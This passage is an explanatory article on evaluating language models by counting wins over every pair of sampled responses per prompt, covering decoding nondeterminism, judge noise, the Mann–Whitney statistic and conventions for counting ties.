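# Comparing two language models by win rates over many sampled responses per prompt

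## Background: sampled responses, judges and win rates

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and generates a reply. To compare two models on open-ended work such as advice, explanation or creative writing, evaluators usually send both the same set of prompts, show the replies to a judge, and count how often the judge prefers each model's reply. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Public leaderboards rely on win rates, and so do developers who need to know whether a new version beats the old one.

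A model can give many different responses (complete answers) to the same prompt, and some may be better than others. When evaluators compare one response from each model, the result therefore depends partly on the models and partly on which responses happened to be sampled. Evaluators can separate these two effects by sampling many responses per prompt from each model and comparing all of one model's responses with all of the other's.

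### How a model produces a response

Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The next step, called decoding, uses some rule to pick a token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

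Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Temperature changes their probabilities like this:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
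| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model looks up the order every time. Software usually treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. At temperature 1, the toy model looks up the order in about 64 draws out of 100 and denies the request in about two.

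Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 before drawing. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the top two tokens add up to only 0.839, so nucleus sampling also keeps the third and drops the denial. After rescaling, the three remaining tokens have probabilities of 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145.

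The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A model therefore has a probability distribution over complete responses to each prompt. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this distribution for the whole system, including its decoding settings. That seems the right distribution to compare. For win rates, model A at temperature 1 and model A at temperature 0.3 are different systems, and an evaluator who wants to know how a deployed model behaves should sample with the settings its users get.

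The greedy response is an unusual choice to represent this distribution. If the top token had a probability of 0.637 at each of twenty steps, the all-greedy sequence would appear about once in 8,000 sampled responses. Many of the others might make the same point in different words, so rarity alone does not make the greedy response misleading, but its quality is not guaranteed to be typical.

### Temperature zero in practice

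In principle, greedy decoding gives one fixed response per prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluation set-ups and language-model judging among the workflows that rely on this, but the assumption is false on most real servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company's researchers asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

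The completions differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. When the researchers installed code whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, though generation was slower.

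Hardware and software can also change a model's responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations when the arithmetic used a common 16-bit format. The variation vanished with 32-bit arithmetic. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software component that computes attention, one of the network's main operations, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Sampled responses are affected too, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that the token probabilities themselves shift between runs, mostly when they are between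 0.1 and 0.9.

A change in the text doesn't always change the verdict, and a judge is unlikely to care whether a response mentions Queens. But an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero gets a narrow range of responses that depends on the server's traffic, and it is hard to say what population those responses represent.

Some commercial models no longer let users turn off random sampling, so anyone evaluating them has to compare random draws. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature and top-p settings. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores them and that later Gemini generations will reject requests that contain them. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had already advised leaving the temperature at 1 because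 lower values could cause looping or worse performance.

### How judges turn responses into wins

Unlike a mathematics problem, a request for help with an awkward letter has no answer key, so a judge has to decide which response is better. The judge may be a paid annotator or a human expert, but it is now more often another language model, which costs far less per verdict.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the main ways to use a language model to judge two responses. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 9. The response with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. A pairwise judge reads both responses and states which is better, or calls a tie if the instructions allow one. Evaluators commonly ask a pairwise judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, because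 the order can affect the verdict. A judge that sees both responses and scores each also counts as pairwise, because the score one response gets can depend on the other.

A reward model is another kind of pointwise judge. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers typically train it on records of which of two responses people preferred, then use its scores to train other models, but an evaluator can also use it to score finished responses. A reward model's score involves no sampling because it generates no text, whereas a language model acting as judge gives its verdict as sampled text, which can change when the evaluator asks again.

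### The simple win rate and its weakness

The simplest win rate uses one response from each model per prompt and one verdict on each pair. A win for model A counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, and the win rate is the average over the prompts. Longjohn and colleagues computed this for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini as A and GPT-4.1 nano as B, on the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversational prompts. Both models used greedy decoding, and a third OpenAI model was the judge. A won on 41 prompts, a win rate of about 51%.

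Suppose that, on a single prompt, A writes an excellent response 60% of the time and a muddled one otherwise, while B always writes the same decent one. A fresh response from A then beats a fresh response from B 60% of the time. This figure is the prompt-level win probability, and by that measure A is the better model on this prompt. Yet B wins a single comparison 40% of the time, and it still wins the majority of eleven fresh pairs about a quarter of the time.

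Greedy decoding does not solve this problem, because it produces more or less the same pair of responses each time, and so the same verdict. If A's greedy response happens to be one of the muddled ones, B wins however often the evaluator repeats the test, which can make the result look reliable.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise from sampling one response per prompt. If 100 separate prompts all had a win probability of 60%, one sampled comparison per prompt would give A about 60 wins, with a standard deviation of five, and A would nearly always come out ahead. The overall win rate from these single samples is noisy but correct on average. The greedy win rate has no such guarantee, because it compares only one particular set of responses from each model, and adding more prompts will not turn it into the win rate that users of the sampled models would see.

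Averaging cannot recover A's win probability on each prompt. Longjohn and colleagues give the example of one prompt where that probability is 0.6 and another where it is 0.99. If each prompt gets a single comparison and A wins both, the two prompts look the same. The difference matters to a developer deciding where a model needs work or whether to trust it with a certain kind of request.

### Three sources of chance

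Suppose model A beats model B on 41 of 80 prompts in a comparison of sampled responses. Someone then repeats the comparison with the same two models and 80 new prompts of the same kind, and A wins 46 times. The new prompts, the new responses or the judge's new verdicts could each have changed the count.

Within-prompt noise is the uncertainty from the randomness of sampling responses to a prompt. This is the 60% problem above, and an evaluator can reduce it by sampling more responses to the same prompts.

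The judge's verdict can vary even when both responses stay fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI judges the same 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on many pairs and close to random on a few. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. These figures probably overstate the randomness in ordinary use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched pairs and shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. With the order shuffled, a judge with a consistent bias toward the first response would have counted as inconsistent.

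The choice of prompts adds another source of noise, called between-prompt noise. The 80 questions in a test represent a much larger population of possible questions, and a different 80 would have suited A a little more or a little less. This noise remains even if the models and judges are perfectly repeatable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which A gets 50 right and B gets 52. The number right would typically vary by about five from one random set of questions to another, so B's lead of two is only weak evidence that it is the better model.

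Wang separates the response part from the prompt part with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Applied to a win rate, and leaving the judge aside, it reads:

variance of a single result = variance across prompts of the win probability + average variance within a prompt

The first term is zero if A has the same win probability on every prompt, and the second is zero if the winner on each prompt stays the same whenever responses are resampled. In real comparisons both terms are above zero, and an evaluator with one response per prompt can estimate only their sum.

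*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits each score into the model's average, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the particular response, a constant offset for the judge, and a remainder that includes the judge's own inconsistency. The judge's offset needs separate treatment because it is a bias, such as constant leniency or a preference for one style, and adding prompts or responses does not reduce it. Only adding other judges can counteract it, and even that does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

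How much of the remaining noise comes from the responses and how much from the judge varies between evaluations. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), drawing fresh responses changed the scores more than rerunning the judges did for all three models tested. Zhu and colleagues, however, estimated almost no response effect on MT-Bench for the two steadiest of their five models. An evaluator can check by first rerunning the judge on stored responses, which shows only the judge's inconsistency, and then drawing fresh responses to the same prompts, which adds the within-prompt noise.

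Between-prompt noise is harder to observe because most evaluators have only one set of prompts, so they have to infer it from how much the results differ from prompt to prompt. They can ignore it if the prompts in that set are the only ones that matter, because then there is no wider population to generalise to. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are all published in advance.

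## Counting wins over every pair of responses

An evaluator can compare each of A's responses to a prompt with each of B's. Ten responses from each model make 100 of these cross-pairs. The share that A wins is an estimate of A's win probability on that prompt, and the average share over all prompts is the cross-pair win rate.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts, and set the decoding settings and any standing instructions to the values that users will get.
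2. Draw N responses from each model to each prompt, making every request in a fresh conversation so that no response can influence the next.
3. Within each prompt, compare every response from A with every response from B. Record 1 if A wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if A loses.
4. Average the N × N results for each prompt.
5. Average the prompt-level figures over the prompts.

Duplicates stay in the sample. If three of A's ten responses are identical, all three count, because users would also get that response fairly often. Refusals and responses that hit the length limit stay in too, unless the product would hide them from users.

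Averaging within each prompt first matters when the number of responses varies between prompts. If one prompt has 20 responses from each model and another has five, they have 400 and 25 cross-pairs. A single average over all 425 would give the first prompt 16 times the weight of the second.

With M prompts, the formula is:

Ŵ = (1/M) Σₘ [ (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(aₘᵢ, bₘⱼ) ]

Here aₘᵢ is A's i-th response to prompt m, bₘⱼ is B's j-th response to the same prompt, and S is the score from step 3 (1, ½ or 0). If A has N responses and B has K, then N × K replaces N².

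### What the win rate estimates

The cross-pair win rate estimates the chance that a new response from A beats a new response from B on a randomly chosen prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Each cross-pair compares one random response from A with one from B, so its expected result is the win probability for that prompt, and the average of all N² results has the same expected value. Because the cross-pairs share responses, 100 of them provide less information than 100 pairs with no responses in common.

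Matching A's first response with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on estimates the same quantity, but the result depends on the arbitrary order of the responses. Suppose A's two responses score 9 and 5 and B's score 7 and 3. Matched in that order, A wins both comparisons. If B's responses were in the reverse order, A would win one and lose one. The cross-pair win rate is 75%, the average of the win rates from the two possible matchings. For any N, it is the average over every possible matching.

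"A randomly chosen prompt" needs a definition, because some prompts may matter more than others. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) defines a target win rate in which each prompt's win probability has a weight. Two equally weighted prompts with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a target of 0.75. If 80% of real requests resembled the first prompt and the weights reflected this, the target would be 0.84. To reduce the amount of human judging, the method tests some prompts more often than others, then corrects for this when it estimates the win rate. With equal weights but no correction, testing the first prompt twice as often as the second would raise the estimate from 0.75 to 0.8.

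A win rate of 55% means that A wins 55% of the comparisons, not that an evaluator should be 55% confident that A is better. With enough prompts and responses, an evaluator could be almost certain of this small advantage.

### Keeping the draws independent

A's responses must be independent of B's. An evaluator can accidentally break this rule by running both models with the same list of seeds, the numbers that determine which random numbers a program uses, because two similar models with the same seed tend to pick the same tokens.

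Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, analysed how sharing random numbers between models affects win rates. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and model A gives the better one 50% of the time and model B 40%. With independent draws, A wins 30% of comparisons, B wins 20% and the rest are ties. With shared random numbers, under the kind of sampling they analyse, A gives the better response whenever B does, so B never wins, A wins 10% and 90% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 55% in both cases, but only because there are two levels of quality. With more levels, sharing can change that figure too.

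They also tested six versions of Meta's Llama models on 500 questions, ten times each, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. Sharing random numbers generally lowered the win rates, which gave no credit for ties. It also gave different ranks to a model and its compressed version, which had ranked joint first when the draws were independent.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues see sharing random numbers as an improvement, because neither model can get luckier draws than the other. They have a strong case on tests with an answer key, because sharing leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged and reduced the samples needed to measure it by up to 75%. But sharing changes the win rate being measured. People choosing between two products do not get responses generated from the same random numbers, so independent draws fit their question better.

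Comparing every cross-pair limits the effect of accidentally using the same seeds for both models. If both models use the same ten seeds, only ten of the 100 cross-pairs share a seed, whereas all ten matched pairs would. Giving each model its own seeds avoids the overlap.

### Scores, ranks and the Mann–Whitney statistic

If a pointwise judge has scored every response, the response with the higher score wins each cross-pair. Suppose that on one prompt A's four responses score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and B's four all score 7. Each 8 beats all four 7s and the 0 loses to all four, so A wins 12 of 16 pairs, or 75%, although its mean score is 6 and B's is 7.

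This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s. U is the number of pairs in which the value from one group exceeds the value from the other, plus half the number of ties. Dividing U by the number of pairs, here N × N, gives the win rate on the prompt. This win rate estimates the probability of superiority. For example, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time.

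Ranks give the same answer without listing the pairs:

1. Put all 2N scores for the prompt in order, with rank 1 for the lowest. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy.
2. Add up the ranks of A's responses to get R.
3. Subtract N(N + 1)/2 to get U, and divide by N².

In the example, the 0 has rank 1. The four 7s occupy ranks 2 to 5, so each gets 3.5, and the three 8s occupy ranks 6 to 8, so each gets 7. A's ranks add up to 1 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 22. Subtracting 4 × 5/2 = 10 leaves 12, and 12/16 is again 75%.

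The subtraction works because a response's rank is one plus the number of responses below it, including those from its own model. If A's responses were ranked only among themselves, their ranks would be 1 to N, which add up to N(N + 1)/2. Subtracting this sum leaves the number of wins over B.

*Large Language Models for Mobile GUI Text Input Generation* (2024), a study of models that fill in text fields in phone apps, uses an equivalent formula under the name "Vargha and Delaney's effect size". With 100 responses per model, the shortcut means sorting 200 scores instead of making 10,000 comparisons. The shortcut doesn't work with a pairwise judge, because its verdicts may not fit any single ranking. The judge might prefer one of A's responses to one of B's, that one to another of A's, and so on back to the first. The average over cross-pairs still has a clear meaning, but the evaluator has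 to collect the judge's verdicts to compute it.

Because the win rate uses only the order of the scores, it suits scales whose steps have no fixed size. A language model that grades from 1 to 9 gives no guarantee that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, make this argument about medical scales, where they consider a difference in means a poor definition of a treatment's effect. They reanalyse a trial in which patients rated their pain from 1 to 5 after surgery:

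| Pain score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the new procedure (22) | 16 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control patients (19) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

There are 22 × 19 = 418 pairs. A pair counts as a win if the treated patient has less pain, and as half a win if the two patients tie. The total is 350 wins, so the win rate is about 84%. Relabelling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would change both means but not the win rate.

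### A precedent in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error to earn rewards such as points in a video game, faced a similar problem before language models became widespread. Running the same training algorithm twice can produce programs of quite different skill, yet papers often compared algorithms by their average score over a few training runs.

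Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended several better summaries, one of which they call the probability of improvement. For algorithm X with N runs and algorithm Y with K runs on task m, it is:

P(Xₘ > Yₘ) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xₘᵢ, yₘⱼ)

Here x and y are the scores of individual runs, and S is again 1, ½ or 0. Averaging over the tasks gives the chance that X outperforms Y on a random task. This is the cross-pair win rate with training runs in place of responses and tasks in place of prompts.

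They applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, using ten runs per task for each algorithm. In several comparisons where researchers had claimed that a new algorithm improved on an older one, the new one had only a 50 to 70% chance of doing better. One new algorithm, UCB-DrAC, had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR, the algorithm it had supposedly improved on.

Agarwal and colleagues present this as one measure among several, partly because it doesn't measure the size of an improvement. They also had to work with small samples. A single run in their main case study took three to five hours, and papers in the field typically reported three to ten runs per task. A language model can often write a response in seconds, so evaluators can usually collect more responses per prompt.

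### Why pairs must stay within a prompt

The formula never compares A's response to one prompt with B's response to another. Suppose that on an easy prompt A scores 9 and B scores 8, and on a hard prompt A scores 3 and B scores 2. A wins on both prompts, so its win rate is 100%. An evaluator who pools the scores gets four comparisons instead:

| | B on the easy prompt (8) | B on the hard prompt (2) |
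|---|---|---|
| A on the easy prompt (9) | A wins | A wins |
| A on the hard prompt (3) | B wins | A wins |

A now wins only 75% of the pairs. Its one loss comes from comparing its response to the hard prompt with B's response to the easy prompt, a choice no user faces.

The error grows with the number of prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts of widely different difficulty, and A scores one point more than B on each. Only 100 of the 10,000 pooled pairs compare responses to the same prompt, and A wins all of them. In the other 9,900, the model with the easier prompt wins, so each model wins half. A's pooled win rate is therefore 50.5%, even though it gave the better response to every prompt. An evaluator can easily make this mistake by giving a standard Mann–Whitney function two columns of scores covering the whole benchmark. The function has to run separately on each prompt.

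Medical statisticians draw a similar distinction. According to *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025), comparing every treated patient with every control patient estimates a population-level effect, while comparing each patient with the most similar one in the other group estimates an individual-level effect. Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so researchers need approximate matches, whereas evaluators of language models can send both models the same prompt.

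Pooling can also hide a real advantage when neither model has higher scores overall. In an example with dice in *Success-Odds* (2020), one therapy has a win probability of 0.57 in each of three groups of patients, yet the two therapies have identical results once the groups are combined. The same thing can happen with scores from 1 to 9:

| Prompt | A's scores | B's scores | Cross-pairs A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
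| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | 1, 6, 8 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 9 | 5 of 9 |

A wins about 56% of the pairs on every prompt. But over the three prompts, each model gets every score from 1 to 9 exactly once, so the pooled win rate is 50%. *Success-Odds* treats this as a paradox and considers the two therapies in its example equal. For someone deciding which model to send a prompt to, the 56% is the right figure, because A is more likely to give the better response on every prompt. It doesn't show that A's scores are higher overall.

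Some evaluators compare whole runs of a benchmark instead of individual responses. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) runs two models repeatedly on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and applies the Mann–Whitney test to the success rates of the complete runs. This is a sound way to test which model tends to get the higher total, but the result can differ greatly from a win rate over responses. If A solves 121, 122 and 123 problems in three runs and B solves 118, 119 and 120, A wins all nine comparisons between runs. But A's cross-pair win rate within individual problems is only 50.9%, counting two correct or two incorrect answers as a tie.

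### The case for using a win rate at all

An evaluator could instead use the same responses to compare, for example, the models' average scores or only each model's best response. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a form of win rate is the only measure that meets two conditions on how it uses preference data. The paper is mainly about training models on such data, but the theorem is about evaluation.

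Their set-up has a distribution of prompts, a model to evaluate, an opponent called the anchor, and a judge. Given a prompt and two responses, the judge has some probability of preferring the first response to the second. In a comparison of A with B, B is the anchor.

Preference-consistency, one of the two conditions, covers the simplest case, in which there is a single prompt and the model and the anchor each give one fixed response. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response, the measure must equal h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. A measure without this property could give a high value to a model that always produces the response the judge prefers less often.

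The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires that if a model behaves like model C 60% of the time and like model D 40% of the time, its value must be 0.6 times C's value plus 0.4 times D's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors. Otherwise the measure would not weight responses by how often the models produce them.

The proof combines the two. Any model with a countable set of possible responses is a mixture of simple models that each give only one response, and prompts and anchors break down in the same way. By prevalence-consistency, the measure is a weighted average over these simple cases, and preference-consistency fixes its value in each. The result is:

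value = average of h(p) over prompts, the model's responses and the anchor's responses

If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

Several alternatives fail the mixture condition. A greedy win rate gives all the weight to one response per model, even if users get sampled ones. Comparing only the best of N responses ignores how often each model produces something that good. Awarding each prompt to the model that wins most of its cross-pairs can exaggerate a model's advantage. If A's win probability were 60% on every prompt, then with enough responses A would take nearly all the prompts, and its reported win rate would be almost 100%.

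The theorem does not determine h, and the choice can matter when the judge is uncertain. Suppose the judge prefers every response from model C to the anchor's with probability p = 0.6. For model D, p is 0.99 for half its responses and 0.2 for the other half, an average of 0.595. C has the slightly higher ordinary win rate, but if h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), D is well ahead, with a value of about 1.60 to C's 0.41. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair and never calls a tie, p is always 0 or 1, and any h with finite values at 0 and 1 puts the models in the same order against a given anchor.

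Average reward, another common measure, fits the theorem only if the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, each response has a score, and the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to another equal the difference between their scores. Average reward is then the log-odds version of the win rate plus a constant. But this is a demanding assumption, and real judges may not satisfy it. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if a judge prefers one response to a second with probability 0.6, and the second to a third with probability 0.7, Bradley–Terry requires the judge to prefer the first to the third with probability about 0.778.

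The theorem also takes the judge's preferences as given, so it does not correct for a biased judge. It does not show that evaluators need many responses per prompt either, because single sampled responses estimate the same win rate with more noise.

The mixture condition is the most debatable part of the argument. It implies that a response's value does not depend on what else the model produces, which is reasonable when one person asks a question and reads one reply. But Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies cases where the condition fails because people compete using the same model. One is the word game Scattergories, in which players are given a category and a letter, name something in the category that starts with that letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer.

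Suppose the task is to name a fish beginning with S. Model A always answers "salmon", while model B gives each of nine valid fish 10% of the time and an invalid answer the other 10%. A judge that checks only validity gives A a win rate of 55%. Now suppose two players play a game in which a valid answer scores only if the other player doesn't give it too. If both use A, they never score, but if both use B, each scores 81% of the time. When Raghavan had language models play the game, the best model depended on how much competition there was.

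## How ties and losses are counted

The cross-pair win rate counts a tie as half a win. Other evaluators count ties differently, so the same verdicts can give very different figures. Suppose that on one prompt A's four responses score 8, 7, 7 and 3, and B's score 7, 7, 6 and 5. A's 8 beats all four of B's responses, each of A's 7s beats two and ties with two, and A's 3 loses to all four. A therefore wins 8 of the 16 cross-pairs, ties 4 and loses 4.

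| Measure | Calculation for A | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict win rate | 8/16 | 50% | 25% | How often is A's response better? |
| Half credit for ties | (8 + 2)/16 | 62.5% | 37.5% | How often would A win if a coin toss settled ties? |
| Ties dropped | 8/12 | 66.7% | 33.3% | When there is a winner, how often is it A? |
| Wins or ties | 12/16 | 75% | 50% | How often is A's response at least as good? |
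| Net benefit | (8 − 4)/16 | 0.25 | −0.25 | How much more often does A win than lose? |
| Win ratio | 8/4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | How many wins does A have per loss? |
| Win odds | (8 + 2)/(4 + 2) | 1.67 | 0.6 | What are A's odds if a coin toss settles ties? |

The last three measures come from medical statistics. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* (Chiaruttini, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2024) gives their standard definitions.

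A developer could truthfully report that A wins half of its comparisons with B, or that A does at least as well as B in three quarters of them. Someone deciding whether to pay more for A may care how often A's response is better, which is the strict win rate. A company replacing an expensive model with a cheap one may only need to know how often the cheap one does at least as well.

A general comparison should use a measure that treats the two models alike. With half credit, or with ties dropped, A's and B's rates add up to 100%, and 50% means that neither is ahead. Swapping the models changes the sign of the net benefit and turns the win ratio and win odds into their reciprocals. The strict win rate and the wins-or-ties rate lack this symmetry. In the example, the two models' strict win rates add up to 75%, and their wins-or-ties rates to 125%. Two identical models that tie on 40% of pairs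 would each have a strict win rate of 30%, so a reader who took 50% as break-even would think each was worse than the other.

The five symmetric measures contain only two different pieces of information. The half-credit win rate is ½ plus half the net benefit, and the win odds are the same rate written as odds. The win ratio is likewise the dropped-ties rate written as odds. A simple formula connects the two groups:

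half-credit win rate − 50% = share of pairs with a winner × (dropped-ties win rate − 50%)

In the example, three quarters of the pairs have a winner, so a lead of 16.7 percentage points among those pairs becomes 12.5 points across all pairs. The symmetric measures always put the same model ahead, but the size of its lead can vary widely between them.

Recent papers use several of these conventions. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, gives each model half a win for a tie. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI systems that propose research ideas, gives neither system any credit for a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties from records of human preferences. All three call the result a win rate or a preference rate, but their percentages are not directly comparable.

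### Evidence from clinical trials

Heart researchers often compare every treated patient with every control patient, and their published counts show how much the convention can matter. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, discuss TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. Among 30,625 pairs, the patient with the device did better in 11,348 and worse in 7,643, and the other 11,634 were ties. The trial reported the win ratio:

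win ratio = 11,348 / 7,643 ≈ 1.48

Half of the ties is 5,817, so the win odds are:

win odds = (11,348 + 5,817) / (7,643 + 5,817) ≈ 1.28

As win rates, these are 59.8% with ties dropped and 56.0% with half credit. Two trials of a heart drug, sacubitril-valsartan, make the effect of ties even clearer. The figures here come from the counts of pairs in each trial:

| Trial | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win ratio | Win odds |
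|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRILUMINATE | 37.1% | 38.0% | 25.0% | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| PARADISE-MI | 15.8% | 70.7% | 13.5% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| PARAGLIDE-HF | 40.0% | 26.6% | 33.4% | 1.20 | 1.14 |

The two drug trials have almost the same win ratio. But in PARADISE-MI most pairs were ties, and treated patients won only 2.3 percentage points more often than they lost, compared with 6.6 points in PARAGLIDE-HF. Ajufo and colleagues conclude that leaving out ties overstates a treatment's effect, and they recommend the win odds in most cases. The win ratio correctly describes the pairs that had a winner, but readers tend to think it describes all the patients. Readers of a model comparison are likely to make the same mistake.

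Dropping ties gives model A a higher win rate than counting each tie as half a win, but it doesn't give stronger evidence that a difference exists. Lee drops ties because they carry no information about direction, and gives a rule for how many comparisons with a winner are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference. For a 60–40 preference, the rule gives 2.63/0.1² = 263. If 40% of comparisons are ties, an evaluator has to collect about 440 comparisons to get 263 with a winner. Half credit shrinks A's margin above 50% from 10 points to 6, so the same rule would seem to require about 730 comparisons. But half-credit results also vary less, because a tie always counts as exactly one half, and correcting for this brings the number back to about 440. The standard-error formulas that Chiaruttini and colleagues give for the win ratio and win odds lead to the same conclusion when the effect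 is small.

TRILUMINATE also shows that a lead can come entirely from a criterion used to break ties. The researchers compared each pair first on death or valve surgery, then, if tied, on hospital stays for heart failure, and finally on whether a quality-of-life score had improved by at least 15 points. The device had 240 more wins than losses on the first criterion, 923 fewer on the second, and 4,388 more on the third. Its whole lead therefore came from the quality-of-life score, which patients reported themselves, knowing which treatment they had received. An evaluator who compares responses on accuracy, and then on style when accuracy is equal, could likewise report a lead that comes entirely from style. Counting wins and losses separately at each step would reveal this.

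### Dropping ties before averaging over prompts

Dropping ties can also give a few cross-pairs too much weight when win rates are averaged over prompts. Suppose that on one prompt A wins 1 of 100 cross-pairs and ties the other 99, and on another it wins 40 and loses 60. If the evaluator drops the ties within each prompt, A's win rates are 100% and 40%, so a single cross-pair puts A well ahead with an average of 70%. If ties get half credit, the rates are 50.5% and 40%, and A is behind with an average of about 45%.

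The dropped-ties win rate is undefined for a prompt on which every pair is a tie, and the win ratio is infinite for a prompt with wins but no losses. An evaluator who wants either measure should therefore average the shares of wins and losses over the prompts before dividing. Here A wins 20.5% of pairs on average and loses 30%, so its dropped-ties rate is 20.5/50.5, or 40.6%. Prompts with few ties still carry more weight in this figure than prompts with many, whereas half credit weights every prompt equally.

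### Right-or-wrong scores

If each response is simply right or wrong, the half-credit win rate is accuracy in another form. Let x be 1 if A's response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y be the same for B. The result of the pair is then:

S = ½ + (x − y)/2

This gives 1 if only A is right, 0 if only B is right, and ½ if both are right or both are wrong, which is exactly the half-credit rule. Averaging over the cross-pairs and then over the prompts gives:

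win rate = ½ + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy)/2

In the earlier HumanEval example, A's accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than B's. Adding half of that difference to 50% gives A's win rate of 50.9%.

Comparing all the pairs therefore adds no information here, and it hides how accurate each model is. Two models have a win rate of 50% against each other whether both are right 90% of the time or both are right 10% of the time. The two accuracies are more informative and easier to compute. Sampling several responses per prompt is still worthwhile because it makes each accuracy estimate more precise.

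The other conventions give results that depend on more than the difference in accuracy. Suppose A is right 99% of the time on a prompt and B 98%. A wins 1.98% of pairs, loses 0.98% and ties the rest. The half-credit win rate is 50.5%, but with ties dropped it is about 67%, and the win ratio is about 2. The larger figures reflect the fact that B makes twice as many errors, which could matter a great deal in medicine or accounting. But few readers who saw a win rate of 67% would guess that the accuracies were only one percentage point apart.

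### Where ties come from

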